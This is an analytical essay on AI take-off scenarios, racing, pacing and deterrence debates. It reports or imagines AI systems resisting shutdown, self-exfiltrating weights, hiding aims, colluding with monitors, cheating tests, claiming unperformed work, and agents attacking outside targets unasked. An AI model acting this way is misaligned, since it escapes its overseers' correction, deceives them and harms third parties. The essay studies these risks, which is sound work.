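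A story can't show that any of this is likely. The vote is believable, since people often put off action that requires sacrifice when the evidence is unclear. Agent-4 is less believable. Training that rewards results over honesty might produce a system with lasting aims shared by hundreds of thousands of copies, but it might also produce a jumble of bad habits, which would be much easier to contain.

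### Dates and later versions

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explains that 2027 was the single most likely year when *AI 2027* came out. It was never the team's median forecast, since a forecaster can think one year is the most likely and still think a later date is more likely than not. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts several times, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones. In its July 2026 scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing.

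The forecasters argue that the story depends more on the speed of take-off than on its date, and that much of it could happen in 2030 or 2035 instead. This seems right, because a later start gives governments longer to prepare but leaves the committee with the same choice once take-off begins. If take-off lasted decades, the argument would be much weaker.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, changes the original in two main ways: OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. A competitor's model has already caused four deaths in intensive care by removing a safety check from hospital software, and the company finds that the model knew the risk. Even so, the pressure to keep up continues. When suspicion falls on Agent-4, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's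 model test each other. The result is ambiguous, but the government makes the right decision and shuts Agent-4 down. The decision comes too late, because the copy in China has already allied with the leading Chinese model, and Agent-4 soon spreads its weights across the internet.

Catastrophe might not require any one AI system to have a coherent secret plan. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research imagines at least three developers within six months of one another and a transition to superintelligence lasting between six months and three years. AI systems regularly deceive their developers in small ways, but they are so useful that no single incident seems serious enough to justify stopping. War, misuse, power grabs and rogue AI all become serious dangers at about the same time, and everyone blames someone else for the race. Hobbhahn describes this as his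 median scenario for how things might go badly, and thinks they could also go very well. Governments would have much less idea what to prepare for in this scenario than in one that depends on a single system's plan.

### A 75% chance of catastrophe

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation released by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives a numerical example of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports the example and builds a model of competition between developers on it. In the example, three leading companies moving at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If the risk were the same every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 7.4% in each month, provided none had happened already.

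The forecasters then suppose a safety-case regime. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would limit that risk. They estimate that this would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%.

All of these figures are judgments. Nobody has observed a take-off, so there are no past cases to calculate a rate from, and the forecasters did not derive the 75% from experiments. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and also tries 25%, which the same regime would reduce to 10%. The 18 months is also uncertain. Gan notes that the project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

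The example still illustrates what its makers believe. They think domestic regulation would nearly halve the risk but leave it close to 50%, which helps explain why they also want an international agreement.

Other experts also link speed to danger, though less starkly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributes 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These are shares of total risk, so they don't show how large the experts think the total is.

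### Christiano's warning

Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take over from people. Developers train models to score well on measures that only approximate helping people, and he worries that models will learn to raise their scores without helping.

This is a much larger version of the problem with the program-repair model that recognises its test inputs. Cheating on one programming test does limited damage, but a model that has learned to do whatever earns approval might, once it is capable enough, find that the surest way to get approval is to take control of the people and machines that give it.

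Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has warned publicly since 2023 that superintelligence may arrive sooner than people once expected and that nobody yet knows how to control it. Hinton's and Christiano's warnings are still expert opinion, but they deserve attention because both men know the technology well. The uncertain step in the argument is from gaming a grader to seeking power, since gaming does not by itself show that a model will seek power.

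### The case against racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against racing in terms of American interests. The United States might lose the race, and the race might also lead to war. Rivals can count missiles much more easily than they can measure AI, so both sides might expect to win, and a state that saw its rival's AI suddenly pulling ahead might attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a war to begin.

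Rendall and colleagues think the worst danger is that the winner of the race loses control of its AI. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, draws money and staff away from it, and encourages secrecy. Responsible developers may also disagree about what is safe, and if any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, drew the opposite lesson in 2024, arguing that America should race so that it has a lead it can use to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, since it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

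They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. If it isn't, American talk of a race could lead China to start racing. China's hidden intentions are hard to judge, but this possibility weakens the common claim that America has no choice but to race.

### Halt, or slow down?

Barnett and Scher (2025), two MIRI researchers, compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda:

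- In "Light-Touch", governments leave developers largely alone, much as they did in 2025.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, dangerous projects.
- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later agree to use them.

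Barnett and Scher assess each scenario for four dangers: loss of control, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule. They find the risk unacceptable in all but the last scenario. A national project, for example, might end the race between American companies, but it would still rush to build systems that nobody knows how to control, give rivals a reason to attack, and leave a few people with enormous power.

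Their preferred plan is to build an off switch before any halt, because people who disagree about when to halt can still agree to build the switch as a precaution. Without one, a government that received convincing evidence of misalignment might have no way to act on it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability but let people keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

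Some opponents of racing doubt that this would work. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be hard for any treaty to police. They put more hope in shared safety research. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share any alignment method it discovers. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But sharing helps only if researchers find a method in time, and a halt would give them longer to look.

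The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Each country would regulate its own developers and check on the others'. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group does not oppose growth, but thinks people must avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

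Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the plan because they think every alternative is worse, but they don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

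## The view that a careful leader or deterrence can manage the race

Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend a slowdown but do not expect governments to agree to it. Some people who take loss of control just as seriously therefore look for ways to survive a race without a treaty to stop it. Some want a careful developer, or a group of democracies, to get ahead and use the time it gains to work on safety. Others expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

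### Why a careful developer would keep going

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of the careful-leader argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democratic world held back, he argues, authoritarian governments would carry on, and nobody has a way to stop them. On this view, restraint by careful developers would change who builds the most powerful AI but have little effect on when it arrives.

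A careful leading company might also make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy the safety methods the company publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This influence is stronger when the careful company leads. But Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

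The argument for states is similar. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, both would have good reason to keep pushing, because AI has so much economic and military value. A country with a clear lead can choose to slow down. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would gain that lead by denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use it to build AI more carefully. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient in frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

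In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which makes a case for racing, Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moments of a take-off. A lead of a month or two would be too short for this, so he urged American laboratories to guard their secrets from China.

### Slowing down without stopping

During 2026, Amodei came to support slowing AI development, though not one company stopping alone. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He proposed "pacing", in which companies keep training models but slowly enough for alignment work and outside checks to keep up. In 2023, he had seen little point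 in a pause because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic, which had dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, also wanted a pause to be possible. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But Fudan University reports that the company expected a pause by one laboratory to accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

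Amodei stated the objection to slowing down alone most plainly in a post on 6 December 2026, which International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of this were "very low", particularly of sustaining it for long, but added that "we should try". Six days earlier, he had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. He now seems to object mainly to the terms of a pause.

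Amodei thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own developers. Export controls, better laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) would hold China back enough for democracies to slow down without being overtaken. China would also restrain its own industry somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party politically, and the two sides would agree on a few narrow matters such as incident hotlines.

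Anthropic has taken small steps of its own. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) mentions that the company waits 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping up such a wait throughout take-off would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

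### What a lead of three, nine or eighteen months can buy

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its only rival, and its newest system needs twelve months of safety work before anyone can safely build the next one. For simplicity, assume the leader has to stop capability research while it does this work. The rival skips the safety work and keeps advancing at the leader's old pace.

After nine months, the rival catches up and the leader still has a quarter of the work to do. The leader can then resume development and accept the risk of skipping the last three months of work. It can finish the work and fall three months behind a developer that has done none of it, so the world faces the danger anyway. Or it can persuade the rival to stop for three months as well.

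| Lead at the start | Safety work done when the rival draws level | Position after a full twelve-month pause | How long the rival must also stop for the leader to finish level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months (25%) | 9 months behind | 9 months |
| 9 months | 9 months (75%) | 3 months behind | 3 months |
| 18 months | All 12 months | 6 months ahead | It need not stop |

A developer with an eighteen-month lead can do all the safety work without anyone else's consent, so whether the work gets done depends on whether the developer wants to do it. If the lead is only three months, the developer's goodwill achieves little, because most of the work depends on a rival that has almost caught up being willing to give up nine months of progress.

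Even these figures overstate how long the leader can pause, because they assume it can use up its whole lead. Amodei wants democracies to slow down while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". If a comfortable margin is three months, the developer with a nine-month lead can pause for only six months, enough for half the work, and the developer with a three-month lead cannot pause at all.

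The rival's speed matters as much as the size of the gap. If a chip shortage halves its pace, the rival needs eighteen months to make nine months' worth of progress, and the leader can finish its twelve months of work while still ahead. This is the argument for export controls as a safety measure. Theft has the opposite effect, since a rival that steals the leader's model on the first day of the pause closes the gap immediately.

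### How long the American lead is

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US leads China in AI research by a few months, which is close to the top row of the table. Parrack calls even that lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy American algorithms or steal model weights overnight, and says American labs are not on track to keep out a determined state.

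A few months is less than the year or two of extra alignment work that Amodei hopes for, so export controls or China's cooperation would have to supply the rest. Lifland thinks the shortfall is far larger, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If the work takes five years, an eighteen-month lead covers less than a third of it. The estimate of how much safety work remains therefore matters more than the exact length of the lead, and is also harder to check.

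Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, an American laboratory could move half its research computing to safety and security and still advance about 1.3 times as fast as its counterpart, which would keep increasing its lead.

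The numbers depend on export controls holding, and they are worse for the United States if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Parrack also assumes that pacing improves safety, because he is asking whether the United States can pace itself and stay ahead of China. A laboratory that outpaces China while using half its computing power for safety might still be moving much too fast to keep control of its own systems.

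Lifland would instead start by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's main plan, so much of the dispute is about whether to risk part of a short lead on talks that may fail. Someone who thinks alignment needs another year may be unwilling to take that risk, but a few months' lead is of little use to someone who thinks it needs ten.

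### Whether the leader would spend its lead

A lead in the race improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would do so, and the officials in *AI 2027* reject a pause because they are winning. A government that wants dominance for its own sake will not slow down just because its lead has grown.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises the same doubt about companies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf does not think such a company should police itself, even if its chief executive's concern is genuine.

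Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily weigh that record, since they rarely see when a company chose speed. His stronger reply is that he wants laws that would bind Anthropic too. Those laws would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees and let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable new model could not be used to help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.

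If Congress passed such laws, the public would no longer have to rely on the leader's good character. Lifland supports the evaluators, the blocking power and the waiting period, but wants the waiting period to be longer. He projects that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The greater difficulty may be passing any law at all. Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there is so much money to be made.

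It is also unclear what the leader would be ahead in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. An eighteen-month lead is long enough for the safety work in the example above, but it is also the one most likely to make a rival consider an attack.

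### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this fear could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

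A huge American project to build superintelligence before anyone else would put China at risk. The United States could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have China at its mercy. The Chinese government would therefore have a reason to disable the project whatever it believed about alignment, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither expects to finish such a project, so neither has much reason to start one.

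Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the buildings.
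5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the lower rungs would usually be enough. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a precedent. They also think defence is much harder than attack. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still bribe its staff or sabotage it during construction.

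The three consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed loop of automated AI research with today's safeguards. They also worry that officials who fear defeat would accept a chance of disaster above 10%. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China could watch it by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. This is a problem for the careful-leader argument, because a rival may see a democracy's lead as a bid for permanent dominance even if the democracy regards it as a safety margin.

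### The conditions that deterrence needs

A threat of sabotage works only if the rival can find the project and stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 90% chance of detecting a secret project and a 90% chance of disabling any project it detects. The project then survives 19% of the time. If the chance of detection falls to 50%, it survives 55% of the time. A government that expects to win lasting control of the world might go ahead even with a 19% chance that its project survives, so sabotage has to be very reliable to deter it.

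Each side must also leave itself open to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that neither could hope to attack and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree formally not to fortify their data centres. They also want each side to know what the other would do at every stage of escalation, and to build data centres far from cities. Governments would have to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats may not deter them.

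States would also need to tell a dangerous project from ordinary business, which may be the hardest condition to meet. AI already does some AI research at every leading company, and Amodei describes a broad spectrum between routine help with code and models that build their successors without people. If a company gradually hands more of its research to AI, a spy could not easily tell when the project becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, but they call the AI inspectors speculative. If such inspections worked, they would also remove one of the main objections to a treaty.

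### Could the threats start a war?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by separate contributors, gives several reasons to worry about sabotage. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. They could attack if they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, even if no AI could really do it. Miles Brundage thinks leaders in that position might feel they had to strike first.

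Hendrycks and colleagues answer that clear warnings, remote data centres and better cyberweapons would keep a conflict limited. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a state could sabotage one with little diplomatic fallout. But sabotage that can pass for an ordinary failure is also a less clear threat. A developer that doesn't recognise it will fix the supposed software fault and carry on, while one that wrongly suspects it may retaliate against an innocent country. Mueller similarly argues that a government cannot credibly promise to punish an attack if it may never learn who carried it out.

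Governments may also do the opposite of what the strategy requires. Mueller lists hardening and concealing facilities as one way to avert attacks on AI projects, and any government that took its project seriously would be tempted to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival, which might attack while it still could.

The threat may also be less credible than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States' serious consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that states contemplate such attacks, but the United States did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let any country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival can hide, disperse and disguise its weapons. If Fearon is right and governments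 believe him, a country that falls behind in AI has less to fear, and so has less reason to bomb a data centre or to race.

Deterrence might hold and still leave the world in a dangerous position. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states would gradually accept inspections to gain the benefits of better AI. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is in the uncertain period before such AI arrives, when governments know little about one another's progress and can easily miscalculate. A standoff would lengthen that period. Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. On that view, the extra time is worth having if someone uses it to make AI safer.

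## The view that progress will be gradual or misalignment manageable

People who propose relying on a careful leader, deterrence or a treaty assume that a take-off would leave little time to correct mistakes. Other researchers doubt this. Some expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, even if it improves quickly in the laboratory. Others think progress could be quick but that developers can keep AI pursuing its intended goals, because customers pay for reliable systems and AI can help with the work. Still others fear a take-off mainly because of misuse or concentrated power. Some people hold several of these views.

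### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known statement of the gradual view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They call AI "normal" but still put it in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that a technology changes society only after people have built products with it and organisations have rearranged their work around those products. Both steps take time, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

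People who expect gradual progress cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant organising and hiring workers differently.

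People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but they took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Regulators and the threat of lawsuits add to the caution.

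The argument also bears on loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably become more capable indefinitely, but they think capability is dangerous only if it brings power, meaning the ability to change the world. They would therefore rather limit a system's power than try to give a powerful system the right goals, as alignment researchers mostly do. They would give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They doubt that having a person approve every decision would help much, because that person tends to start rubber-stamping them, as the officials in the British Take-Off scenario do.

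They also expect organisations to weed out badly behaved systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could tell us whether it is. An asteroid called YR4 offers a comparison. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but that figure reflected their uncertainty about its course, which more measurements resolved. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it any closer, whereas developers learn about very capable AI largely by building it.

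### AI research as the exception

Most of these constraints might not slow AI research. A developer can use AI for its own research without finding customers or redesigning a factory, and usually without a regulator's approval. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems join it. AI could then pass the expert threshold while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use an earlier version.

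Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that automation would increase gradually because developers already used AI heavily. They also argued that the pace inside the laboratory matters less than it seems to, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They have since qualified the second argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they grant that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The same might be true of a misaligned system with internet access.

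The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people's work will be to specify what AI should do and oversee it. The blogger sees no reason why AI could not learn to manage other AI, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any job and then train AI on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor think people using AI will keep up with AI alone in most fields. In their view, superhuman speed matters in few fields, and in others, such as predicting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do. They accept that chess is different, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The dispute is therefore largely about how many fields resemble chess, and AI research might be one of them.

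### What the results of 2026 did to the argument

The economic part of the argument has held up so far, although one year is weak evidence for a theory about decades. Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, agreed in 2026 that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

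Kapoor and Narayanan's claims about what AI can do look weaker. In 2025 they thought its effect on real software engineering was probably modest, and expected AI to far outperform people at few intellectual tasks. By May 2026, in a post that otherwise criticised Google's account of AI agents building an operating system, they accepted that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods almost unaided. AI has also advanced in mathematics. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning is 125 pages long.

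The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down, also counts against the idea that AI systems will prove reliable in harmless settings before anyone lets them do something consequential.

Other predictions are harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that won debates or raised more money for charity would be some evidence against the second prediction but wouldn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

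Their position has shifted in response. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the normal-technology framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, occurs. This is a large exception, because a framework that holds only until AI starts improving itself cannot be used to argue that AI will not do so. Narayanan still says that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and nothing in 2026 has refuted this.

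By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They now base their doubts about self-improvement on a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced fast, and open-ended ones. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Nature*, describes the test behind this view. Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions from two papers, six days for each and $3,000 of computing. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, and left much of its time unused. The papers' authors scored its attempts 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

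Other tests in October found similar limits. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found that none of 135 papers written by AI agents met all the conditions that scientists had set for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training method that people had invented. AI does much better on shorter tasks. OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Kapoor's system also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. The gap seems real, but these results can't show whether it will last.

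### Slower paths in the OECD's scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) do not rule out slow progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They describe four paths, all of which they consider plausible, and give none a probability. The paper does not state the OECD's official view, but it draws on experts from several countries, who had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

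| Path | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors | Give detailed prompts and check the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Set broad directions and limits |
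| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise its own plans | Collaborate where necessary |

The case for the slower paths rests partly on how much computing power past progress has required. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year, and five more years at that pace would require over a thousand times as much as now. Models have improved fairly predictably as they have grown, but that pattern could break down. Some experts also think that current AI relies mostly on sophisticated memorisation and so might reach a ceiling, though others dispute this.

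The paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, and AI has already advanced beyond the plateau in the paper's lowest projection. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. The British scenarios, published four months later, assume more capable AI even where progress slows.

A slower path would not necessarily be safe. Even if progress merely continues, AI systems could work with considerable autonomy for the equivalent of a month, giving a misaligned system ample opportunity to do damage. The main advantage of gradual progress is that people would have more time to notice and respond.

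### Whether safety pays

If customers punish unsafe products, competition should make developers more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened with self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, had the best safety record and became the leader. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI in general, because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

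Customers have good reason to care about how reliable current AI agents are. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. A company that closed this gap would have a better and safer product.

But customers can only punish a company for harms they notice. A car crash is obvious and easy to trace to the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over how much harm the platforms do and companies have had less reason to fix it. Misalignment could be even harder to notice, because an AI that hides its aims would look like an excellent product, as the leading system in the British Take-Off scenario does.

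Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation to stop AI developers from cutting corners on safety. Steamboat companies, meatpackers and airlines all cut corners while the harm fell on other people, and stopped once the law held the companies responsible for it. These cases are good evidence that regulation works when an industry can survive its accidents and learn from them, but much weaker evidence that it would work when an accident might leave no chance to learn.

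It also says little about races between governments. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. An accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that built it, so governments never raced to build stations by neglecting safety. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and the governments in the take-off scenarios are racing for military advantage. If a government lost control of an AI that could copy itself abroad, the harm would also spread to other countries.

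### Alignment that improves along with capability

Barak offers a more technical reason for optimism. He does not think anyone has solved alignment, and lists dishonesty, disobedience and cheating on tests among the faults of current models. But he finds that these faults are usually related to the task, a pattern he calls "bounded misalignment". A model asked to repair a program might fake the repair or break a rule to finish, but it does not pretend to repair the program while secretly working towards an unrelated goal of its own.

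If he is right, AI can monitor AI. Suppose that four monitors each catch 60% of failures and make independent mistakes. Together they would catch about 97%. If all four were secretly colluding with the system they were watching, they would catch nothing, and adding more like them would not help. Even honest monitors would share blind spots, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a developer could keep improving the monitoring, and could use its most capable models as monitors instead of older, weaker ones.

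Barak describes automated AI research as a continuous process in which each system helps to build the next, and doubts that the amount of misalignment would stay constant. If each generation had 80% as much misalignment as the one before, about a tenth of the original amount would remain after ten generations, whereas if each had 20% more, the amount would grow about sixfold. These illustrative figures show why a small difference in how well AI helps with alignment could have a large effect once AI does most of the research. Barak is hopeful that developers can make misalignment shrink through "execution and investment rather than new discoveries", but says this remains to be seen.

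A reader convinced by *AI 2027* would reply that a model with a hidden goal would also appear to have bounded misalignment. Barak accepts that testing for such goals is difficult and will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. He proposes monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming when it first appears, while the model is still bad at it. This works if scheming develops gradually, but fails if the first clumsy attempts go unnoticed or if correcting them teaches the model to hide better.

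Open-ended research is also what AI currently does worst, and much alignment research is open-ended. In Welleck's test, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because the AI claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. This result supports the view that progress will be slow, but it is also evidence against relying on AI to do safety research. A developer could check such papers carefully and reject them, but checking takes the expert time that automation was supposed to save.

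### Misuse, concentrated power and a "hot mess"

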